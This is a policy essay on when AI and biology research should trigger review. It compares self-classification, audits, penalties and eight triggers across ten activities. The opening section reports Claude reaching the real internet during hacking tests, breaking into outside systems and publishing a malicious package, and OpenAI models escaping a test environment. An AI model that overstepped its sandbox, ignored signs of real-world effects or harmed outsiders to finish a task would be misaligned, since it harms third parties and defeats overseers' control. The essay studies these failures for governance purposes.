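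A rule that requires review when an agent is given access fails if nobody knows that the access exists. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six in which Claude had reached the real internet and broken into the systems of outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. The prompt had told Claude that there was no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left one open. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Nobody had decided to grant internet access, so there was no decision to trigger a review.

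OpenAI's models reached the model-hosting company Hugging Face differently, through a previously unknown flaw in their test environment. The law firm Lowenstein cautions that two such disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. They do show that labels such as "sealed" need to be checked.

Claude's behavior was a cause, along with its access. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. For models with strong hacking skills, it would be sensible to treat a test environment as connected to the internet until people who did not build it have checked every route out. Live monitoring would still be necessary because a check can miss flaws that nobody knows about.

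### Research and commercial use

Current rules treat research and commercial agents differently, but most of these cases would fall outside both sets of rules. Sending unwanted email to strangers, for example, may not count as human-subjects research or as a use on the EU's high-risk list.

The access trigger should apply whatever the purpose, because a false accusation does a stranger the same harm when the sender is doing research. A research exemption would also be easy to claim. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a "social experiment", and AI Village could make a much better case that its own project was research.

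The timing and depth of review can still differ. Researchers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, as AISI and Anthropic did, so each run may be more dangerous than an ordinary customer task. Commercial agents usually keep their safeguards but run far more often. Suppose an agent sends a harmful message once in every 100,000 tasks. A study of 500 tasks would have about a 0.5% chance of producing one, while a product that handles 10 million tasks a day would produce about 100 daily. The study needs a check of its set-up before the first run, while the product needs a review before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, because a short trial would probably miss the problem.

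Companies that use a commercial agent would review only the access they add. If a hotel connects an approved booking assistant to its reservation system, the hotel should check whether the assistant can cancel other guests' bookings, but it need not test the model again.

Researchers can replace outsiders with people who have agreed to take part, an option businesses usually lack. Andon Labs did this in Project Vend by standing in for the wholesalers. AI Village could have asked for volunteers to receive its agents' emails, although it would then have learned less about how strangers react. If a study depends on strangers not knowing they are part of it, access reviewers should refer it to an ethics committee to consider consent before any agent sends a message.

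## Who decides whether a project meets a trigger?

An access record can show that an agent received an email account, but somebody still has to decide whether this counts as contact with outsiders. Somebody must also interpret words such as "research", "high-risk" and "substantial", which people with different interests read differently. Laws and institutions assign these decisions to one or more of five parties.

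| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher or project team | Knows the project best | Saves time and money by answering "no" |
| An office in the same institution | Sees many projects and can question staff | Shares the institution's interest in grants or sales |
| An independent body | Has no stake in the project | Knows little beyond what the team discloses |
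| A regulator | Can demand documents and impose penalties | Has few staff, who work far from the projects |
| An automatic rule | Gives everyone the same quick answer | Depends on the accuracy of what people enter |

Researchers who decide whether their own projects meet a trigger have an incentive to say no, because a "yes" brings forms, delay and possibly a refusal, while a "no" has no consequences unless someone checks it. Even an honest scientist who believes her project is safe will tend to interpret ambiguous wording in its favour, and so will a manager with a launch date.

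Outsiders instead lack knowledge, because they usually classify a project from a few pages that the team wrote. If an application describes a model that "supports protein engineering", a reviewer may never learn that its training data includes human viruses. Outsiders may also have an incentive to be too cautious, since the public may blame an official for an accident but seldom for a pointless delay. This may help explain why NIH paused tuberculosis studies that its own specialists reportedly considered safe.

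### The chain of signatures in US biology

The July 2026 US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research uses four of the five deciders, one after another, in a five-step procedure. A project raises concern if it could both produce any of seven listed outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily, and seriously harm society.

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets the definition, or has the potential to, and attests to the answer in writing.
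2. If the answer may be "yes", the researcher works on an initial risk-benefit analysis with the institution's review entity. This committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
3. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The institution also attests that the researcher classified the project correctly.
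4. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for risky projects that the researcher and the institution missed.
5. If the agency is considering a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and the committee write a full risk assessment and a plan to prevent dangerous work. A single national review body then advises the agency, within 90 days if practicable.

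The national body is less independent than its official name, the "independent third-party review body", suggests. Federal funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials as well as outside experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. In a health emergency or a matter critical to national security, agency heads can request a review that takes no more than 30 days.

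A project judged to meet a trigger goes to two committees, while any other project needs only a certification by the institution and a check by the agency. The national body may also randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy doesn't require it to audit any.

Auditing is light, but the penalties for violations are severe. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules, for example by deliberately filing a false negative attestation, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may also treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. Every award is supposed to include a term that makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by deception, and whistleblowers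 can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery.

Researchers can also face the five-year penalty for failing to "recognize" that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous, or for failing to report it within 24 hours. This gives them a reason to watch for danger, but it also penalises honest misjudgements of a vague definition.

Officials have already had to rely on researchers' own knowledge. On 18 June 2025, NIH ordered all award holders to search their current projects, including unfunded collaborations, for dangerous research that the agency had not identified. The deadline was 30 June, which gave large universities only twelve days to apply a disputed definition to thousands of projects.

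### What is in force

Most of this procedure was not yet operating in mid-November 2026. The national body was due within 90 days, by 18 October, and institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their review committees. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' own guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH adopted the shorter one, which ended on 17 November. On 16 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still placed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

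The suspension that President Trump ordered in May 2025 continues until the guidance and the national body are both in place. NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research that month (*Implementation Update*, 2025). UCLA (2026) told its lead researchers at the end of July that they did not need to do anything immediately. The ban therefore took effect well before the review meant to decide which projects are banned.

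### How universities decide on exemptions

Universities have much longer experience with a similar decision, whether a study of human subjects is exempt from full IRB review. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* allows only IRB staff to decide, and cites a federal recommendation against leaving the decision to researchers because of their potential conflict of interest. That recommendation isn't binding, and the University of California, Irvine, has an "exempt self-determination" process. Agapito, Ng and colleagues used it in *Neuropsychiatric complications and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors*, a study of health records without identifying details. Kaushik and colleagues' view that a board must certify every exemption therefore doesn't match practice everywhere.

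Leaving the decision to an office inside the university tends to produce too much review. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined the policies of 50 leading US research institutions. It found that many put exempt studies through the same process as other research, which it called "over-compliance". A likely reason is that the university would be held responsible for a missed case, while the delay from an unnecessary review falls on the researcher.

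The best evidence on how often researchers and boards disagree comes from a pilot at ten universities between 2014 and 2017. Researchers answered questions about their study in an online "wizard", which then determined whether the study was exempt. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions, built the wizard. Each university's IRB judged the same studies independently. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports the results for 542 studies.

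| What happened | Studies |
|---|---|
| The wizard gave a decision | 264 |
| The wizard flagged a concern, such as child participants | About 30% of the total |
| The answers suggested that the researcher had misunderstood "research" or "human subjects" | 120 |

The wizard and the board agreed on 81% of the 264 decisions and disagreed on about 50. In at least ten of the disagreements, the university applied stricter criteria than the federal rules require, and in up to 23 the researcher had misunderstood the exemption categories. Without these disagreements, agreement would have been about 94%. More worryingly, 120 researchers, more than a fifth of the total, had trouble with the basic definitions before they reached the question of exemption.

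The pilot measured the knowledge problem much better than the incentive problem, because every study also went to a board and researchers had little to gain from a misleading answer. Agreement also doesn't prove that either side was right. One serious gap in the wizard was that it did not adequately screen for studies that collected sensitive information, such as drug use, along with people's identities. Its designers later added questions about this and clearer definitions.

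Researchers using the wizard took less than 15 minutes on average, so an automatic rule can save a lot of work on simple cases. The US government proposed an official tool in 2015 but did not require one in its final rule. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, the research community said it could not support a tool it had no chance to review and validate. Checklists also still require judgement. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* warns that the line between research and a hospital's efforts to improve its own care remains subjective, that the threshold can vary between institutions, and that a board may disagree with the checklist's answer.

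A board cannot approve a study retrospectively. *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* notes that a researcher who wrongly skips review can't publish the results in a peer-reviewed journal or use the data in an application to a regulator. This strongly deters university scientists, even without inspections, but it means little to a company that never planned to publish.

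### Employers who decide that a law does not cover them

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, leaves employers to decide whether their hiring tools need an audit. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that definition if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor or is used to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight can conclude that the law does not apply.

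Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found published audits for 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices for 13 (3.3%). Some of the other employers may have had no automated tool, and others may have judged that theirs was outside the law's scope, so they had not necessarily broken the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns of this "null compliance".

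Nearly all the published audits showed an impact ratio above 0.8. This ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, since a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue.

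The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the state's auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was likely to fail, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them can't complain about it.

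### Putting a "no" on record

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem by making providers record a decision that a system is exempt. A provider that uses one of the Act's four filter conditions to exempt a system must document its reasons before selling it, give them to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In the Act as first adopted, the entry names the condition and summarises the provider's grounds for relying on it. Entries on policing and migration go into a non-public section. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the 2026 amendments kept it.

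Registration gives inspectors a list of doubtful cases to start from. If an authority has good reason to think a provider misclassified a system, it can evaluate the system and order corrections. A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. New York's inspectors would have had a much easier job with a similar list of employers that used hiring software and considered it exempt.

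The database still omits providers that deny having a listed purpose, because only those that accept that their system is on the list and then claim an exemption have to register. A company that calls its applicant-ranking tool "workflow software" would have no entry. Nobody can yet measure how common this is, because the duties for listed uses do not begin until December 2027.

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk without waiting for the company to classify it, even if the model is below the compute threshold. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The Commission can use this power only on models it knows about, so it could easily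 miss an unannounced internal model.

### What an audit does to a false answer

An audit deters a false "not covered" answer only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the answer saves. The expected payoff is:

saving − (audit rate × chance that an audit finds the truth × penalty)

In an invented example, a scientist knows that her project needs review, which would cost her laboratory $50,000 in delay and staff time. An audit would uncover a false answer half the time. The laboratory receives $500,000 a year in federal money, so losing that money for five years would cost it $2.5 million.

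| Audit rate | Penalty | Expected loss | Payoff from a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Five years without funding | $312,500 | −$262,500 |
| 25% | One year without funding | $62,500 | −$12,500 |
| 2% | Five years without funding | $25,000 | +$25,000 |
| 2% | One year without funding | $5,000 | +$45,000 |

The biology policy's maximum audit rate and penalty would easily deter her, but a low audit rate would not, even with the maximum penalty. Agency staff, who read the proposals, might also catch her, or a colleague might report her. These risks matter most when audits are rare.

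The result changes if an honest answer could end the project. Suppose the scientist also expects a 50% chance that reviewers would refuse her a $1 million grant. A false answer then saves her $550,000, which is more than the expected loss of $312,500 under the toughest row of the table. To deter her, auditors would have to check 44% of negative answers, which is above the 25% limit, or stay at that limit and detect 88% of the false answers they check. A ban therefore needs much stronger checking than a review that usually ends in approval.

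Heavy penalties also affect honest people. Suppose another scientist in the same position thinks there is a 20% chance that her project is covered. If she answers "no" under the toughest row, her expected loss is $62,500 (20% of $312,500). Review costs $50,000, so she will send the project to review even though it probably doesn't need it. Agencies could avoid much of this waste by offering quick rulings on doubtful cases and promising not to punish anyone who described the project accurately and followed the ruling.

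New York City's law has the opposite weakness. It fines employers up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations could cost an employer almost $550,000. But an employer who puts the chance of getting caught at 1% would expect to pay only about $5,500, which may well be less than the price of the audit.

### Inside frontier developers

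Employees and executives decide whether a frontier model has crossed a company's own threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also make these decisions internally.

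There is a good case for letting the company make the first decision, because outsiders have not seen the unreleased model. METR could calculate how close Anthropic was to its automated-research threshold only because the company showed it the unredacted report. But executives who answer to investors and know that competitors are close behind have as strong a reason as any researcher with a grant deadline to decide that a project doesn't meet the trigger. An internal advisory group reduces this pressure only if its members can disagree without harming their careers.

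Fines add little pressure in the other direction. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the large developers its law covers, and delaying an important model could cost such a company far more. The chance that an employee will speak up probably matters more than the fine. At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the company's full Risk Reports, and California protects whistleblowers, so a plainly false classification would require many people to stay silent. These safeguards work less well in borderline cases, where employees may honestly disagree and nobody has an obvious wrong to report.

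Developers could rely more on automatic rules to classify individual experiments. A developer's own computers start its training runs and issue its permissions, so the company could block any job that uses a restricted model until a reviewer approves it. Staff would enter facts, such as the model, the data and who will have access, rather than judge whether the work is dangerous. The rules would not flag a hacking dataset that a researcher had described as ordinary code. A reviewer from outside the team could catch some of these cases by opening the datasets used in a random sample of the jobs that ran without review.

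## How do the triggers compare on the same ten activities?

Each trigger does well on the cases it was designed for. The table below applies all eight to the same ten activities, using existing law where there is any: the Common Rule for human participants, the EU's rules on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), the EU's list of high-risk uses, the British test of whether children are likely to use a service, and the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that the Common Rule binds companies and that the British test covers every chatbot, which makes both triggers look broader than they are.

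No comparable law covers the other triggers, so the table relies on company policies and proposals. The capability column uses companies' own thresholds. The data column includes the two highest Biosecurity Data Levels. The experiment column uses the three-condition rule (a dangerous aim, a capable model and loose access). The last column uses the four-part rule for agents (outside contact, spending, live systems and hazardous equipment). "Maybe" marks a cell on which people could reasonably disagree.

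| Activity | Participants | Data | Listed use | Young users | Compute | Capability | Dangerous experiment | Agent access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Maybe: paid raters | Yes | No | No | Yes | Maybe: only forecasts exist | Yes | No |
| Tuning a small biology model on data about human viruses | No | Yes | No | No | No | Maybe: nobody has to test it | Maybe: depends on its skill | No |
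| Training a deceptive small model in isolation | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tuning an open model to measure worst-case misuse | No | Maybe: depends on the biology data | No | No | No | Maybe: the experiment will tell | Yes, but only to register | No |
| Surveying 200 chatbot users | Maybe: probably exempt | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Releasing a companion chatbot that teenagers will use | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
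| Selling a tool that ranks job applicants | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Giving an agent an email account and a budget | Maybe: strangers get its emails | Maybe: the inbox is personal | Maybe: depends on the task | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Using an unreleased model for AI research in-house | No | No | No | No | Maybe: counted at training | Yes | No | Maybe: if it can change live systems |
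| Scraping public posts for training | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the 80 cells, 12 are a clear yes and another 12 are arguable.

Three of the activities need a short check at most. The deceptive model is too weak to do much, the survey is routine, and an ordinary privacy assessment can deal with the scraping. The other seven deserve a full review. A privacy regulator might want a full review of the scraping too, which would make the data trigger look better.

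### Dangerous activities that few triggers reach

Four of the seven dangerous activities are not certain to meet any existing legal trigger: the small biology model, the worst-case tuning, the agent, and the in-house use of an unreleased model. The hiring tool and the companion chatbot are easier to catch because they harm people the law already protects, such as job applicants and children, whereas nobody can yet say who might get hurt when a team tunes a virus model.

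Compute thresholds can also miss new in-house uses of a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties only to training, not to inference (running the finished model). A company that has crossed a threshold once can therefore put the model to new uses without crossing it again. The paper also notes that the EU's duties for systems a company uses internally are still undeveloped.

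Outside review of the worst-case tuning depends on the developer's goodwill. No law required OpenAI to consult outsiders when it tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenAI still let outside organisations see earlier, unpublished drafts, criticise its risk assessment and recommend changes.

An activity can also trigger a review that misses its main risks. Training a frontier model meets the data trigger, but a DPIA would hardly cover weapons or hacking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing thresholds that match the purpose of the rule, such as test results to prevent misuse or numbers of users to prevent widespread disruption. By that standard, only the compute, capability and experiment triggers suit frontier training.

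### Triggers that mostly flag harmless work

The participants trigger has no clear "yes" in the table, and the only activity it was designed for is the harmless survey. The data trigger has five, more than any other, and four of those activities are dangerous. The table makes the data trigger look better than it is, because most organisations that use personal data do something low-risk, like the town library that predicts late books. The compute, listed uses and young users triggers each flag only one activity, a dangerous one in each case.

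Low-risk studies can make up most of what a university reviews, and labelling them "exempt" does not necessarily make their reviews quick. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) recorded 122 decisions on new studies in the third quarter of 2026, of which 81 were exemptions, 32 were expedited reviews and nine went to the full board. The median wait was 22 days for the full board, five for an expedited review and seven for an exemption, so the studies with the least risk waited slightly longer than those that needed an expedited review. These figures cover one university for three months, and they measure days of waiting rather than hours of work.

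### The cheapest way round each trigger

| Trigger | Cheapest way round | Does the danger shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Test the model without people, or call the study product improvement | No |
| Data | Rate the risk as low in one's own assessment | No |
| Listed use | Rule out the listed use in the sales material | Only if customers comply |
| Young users | Never ask ages, where the law depends on knowing them | No |
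| Compute | Build on another developer's model | Not if that model is strong |
| Capability | Test the model badly | No |
| Dangerous experiment | Describe the work as ordinary development | No |
| Agent access | Have a person approve every message unread | No |

Only the way round compute requires a different engineering plan. The others take some careful wording or a little neglect.

Even when the trigger is compute, a developer may find it easier to report a false figure than to change its plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on self-reported figures from developers. None had an independent technical way to check those figures, or to detect whether a developer had left out a training run or split one across reporting boundaries.

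Companies can legally avoid some triggers, for example by giving managers the main say so that New York City's law on hiring tools does not apply. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a law firm's summary, describes state bills that would close this gap and let rejected applicants sue. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit under the city's law that they could find by early November 2024, and these covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the rest may not use such tools in the city, but the figure is consistent with a trigger that is easy to avoid.

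### Three ways of combining triggers

A rule can require review for any activity that meets at least one trigger. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar approach, with one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, so that a specialised model with poor general scores can still qualify.

A rule can instead require several triggers together, as Americans for Responsible Innovation does when it asks for both a large training run and heavy spending.

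The remaining option is triage, a quick check of everything a broad trigger flags. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a version in which regulators with technical knowledge can grant exemptions quickly.

The next table applies each rule to the ten activities. As in the earlier invented example, a full review takes 20 hours and a quick check takes one. The last two rows assume that the quick check makes no mistakes.

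| Rule | "Maybe" counts as | Dangerous activities caught (of 7) | Milder activities fully reviewed (of 3) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger | No | 7 | 1 | 160 |
| Any one trigger | Yes | 7 | 2 | 180 |
| At least two triggers | No | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| At least two triggers | Yes | 7 | 0 | 140 |
| Any one trigger, then a quick check | No | 7 | 0 | 148 |
| Any one trigger, then a quick check | Yes | 7 | 0 | 149 |

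Requiring two triggers looks perfect if every "maybe" counts as a yes. But teams usually make that judgement about their own work, and if they answer no each time, the rule catches only frontier training, the companion chatbot and the hiring tool, and misses the same four activities that are already hard to reach through law. A team can also escape review by avoiding either of the two triggers.

The any-one rule catches all seven dangerous activities even without the doubtful cells, because each activity has at least one clear "yes". However, several of those answers come from proposals and company policies. If the proposals for pathogen data, experiments and agents were not adopted, and companies dropped their own thresholds, the any-one rule would miss the same four activities.

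The quick check saves little time here because seven of the ten activities need a full review anyway, but it saves a lot once harmless work outnumbers dangerous work. If the organisation also ran 90 more surveys and every "maybe" counted as a yes, reviewers would spend 1,980 hours under the any-one rule. With the quick check, they would spend 239 hours and catch the same seven activities.

### What happened when regulators cut low-risk reviews

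The US National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites estimates that the typical academic researcher in the US spends more than 40% of research time on administrative and regulatory matters, of which ethics review is only one part. More usefully, it points out that when rules ignore differences in risk, they divert researchers' effort from high-risk work to low-risk work.

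The 2018 revision of the Common Rule tried to correct this for research on people. It took effect in January 2019, increased the number of exempt categories from six to eight, and ended mandatory annual re-review for studies that were approved by the expedited route or had only data analysis left. An earlier proposal would have removed some low-risk studies from review entirely, without checking that they qualified.

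*Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) compares audits of more than 100 US Department of Veterans Affairs research sites from before and after the rule was revised.

| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies exempt from full review | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Audited studies that needed continuing review | 83.2% | 46.9% |
| Serious, unexpected harms from research, per 100 audited studies | 0.39 | 0.78 |
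| Required consent forms missing or unsigned | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Required permissions to use health records missing | 0.56% | 0.85% |

The workload fell a lot. The rate of serious harm varied from year to year with no significant trend, although 25 cases in 2024 are too few to rule out a modest rise. Missing consent forms and permissions became significantly more common, and so did research that continued after its approval lapsed. Tsan concludes that the reform weakened protection.

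That conclusion goes further than the data allow. No comparison group of sites kept the old rules. Missing forms and permissions were most common in 2021, during the pandemic, but the rates were very low throughout. In 2024, auditors found 84 missing or unsigned consent forms among 71,724. Removing the simplest studies may also have left a harder mix behind. Regulators can reasonably conclude that dropping routine reviews caused no large increase in serious harm, and that they should keep auditing consent afterward.

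The reform also added some work. According to the National Academies, boards had to write new forms and procedures for the "limited IRB review" attached to some of the new exemptions, and have applied the exemptions inconsistently.

#### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH is proposing a larger change in biology. Its current guidelines, which date back nearly 50 years, apply to research that uses a particular technique, making recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes a policy that would apply to any laboratory work with biohazards that poses a known or potential risk to human health. The policy would cover natural microbes that cause disease in people, toxins, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants.

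The scope would be wider, but many projects would get a lighter review. The training organisation CITI Program (2026) describes three levels:

- NIH and the institution's biosafety committee must both approve the riskiest work, such as some research on new microbes that nobody has yet classified.
- The full committee reviews most other work.
- One or a few committee members can approve listed low-risk work, or pass it to the full committee if they have doubts.

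At present, a single member cannot approve anything on the committee's behalf. NIH (2026) lists what would qualify for this lighter review, including experiments with well-known cell lines and with unmodified microbes in Risk Group 2, the second-lowest of four risk levels. A laboratory that studies ordinary salmonella without altering its genes would therefore come under the policy for the first time, but one committee member could approve the work.

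ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, had asked for this kind of change from a technique-based trigger to a risk-based one. Its members would do much of the resulting work, but they also know where the old trigger fails.

The draft might not reduce the total burden. Institutions would have to get NIH's approval of a written assurance, use set templates, and keep minutes and incident reports online for at least five years. The policy would also cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Nobody yet knows whether the lighter reviews will save more work than the new paperwork adds.

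A training-compute threshold resembles NIH's old trigger because it depends on how people build something and only indirectly on what the result can do. NIH's draft shows one way to replace such a trigger, but biologists can draw on decades of experience to sort microbes into risk groups, and nobody has an equivalent classification for AI models.

### Few bright lines or light checks for everyone

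The deepest disagreement is about scope. Some people want a few easily checked limits that trigger demanding review of a small number of projects. Others want a light first check of many projects.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a clear threshold based on compute. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so once or twice a year, so strict review would burden almost nobody else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous abilities cannot find failures nobody has thought of. It would use compute as the main trigger for stopping work, and capability tests to adjust the limit as training becomes more efficient.

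Reviewers are also scarce. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. It warns that a threshold requiring too many audits could encourage auditors to do them quickly and badly.

Supporters of broad scope answer that nobody can draw the right lines in advance, and that an early light check can still change a project. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) proposes that AI conferences require an ethics submission before they accept a full paper for review. But the same study found that ethics concerns often come from a single reviewer. A quick check by one person could easily miss a problem that a colleague would have spotted. NIH's lightest level has the same weakness.

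Much of the dispute is about whether a light check would stay light. Experience with IRBs is discouraging, since Boston University's exemptions took a median of a week and universities add their own requirements when they fear blame. A legal time limit would help by letting a project go ahead if the checker has not flagged it by the deadline. This would suit surveys better than virus models, which should not go ahead just because an overworked reviewer has not responded.

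The comparison also depends on how much of the danger comes from the largest developers. Of the activities in the table, they would carry out the frontier training, the in-house research and perhaps the worst-case tuning. A start-up could release the companion chatbot, a software firm could sell the hiring tool, and almost anyone could set up the agent. Supporters of bright lines can accept this and still argue that one badly handled frontier model could do more harm than every hiring tool combined. If they are right, catching two or three of the seven activities may be worth more than catching the other four.

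The small biology model is the hardest case for that reply, because it could contribute to an epidemic and a laboratory with a modest budget could build it. But a bright line based on the most dangerous pathogen data, rather than on FLOP, would cover the model.
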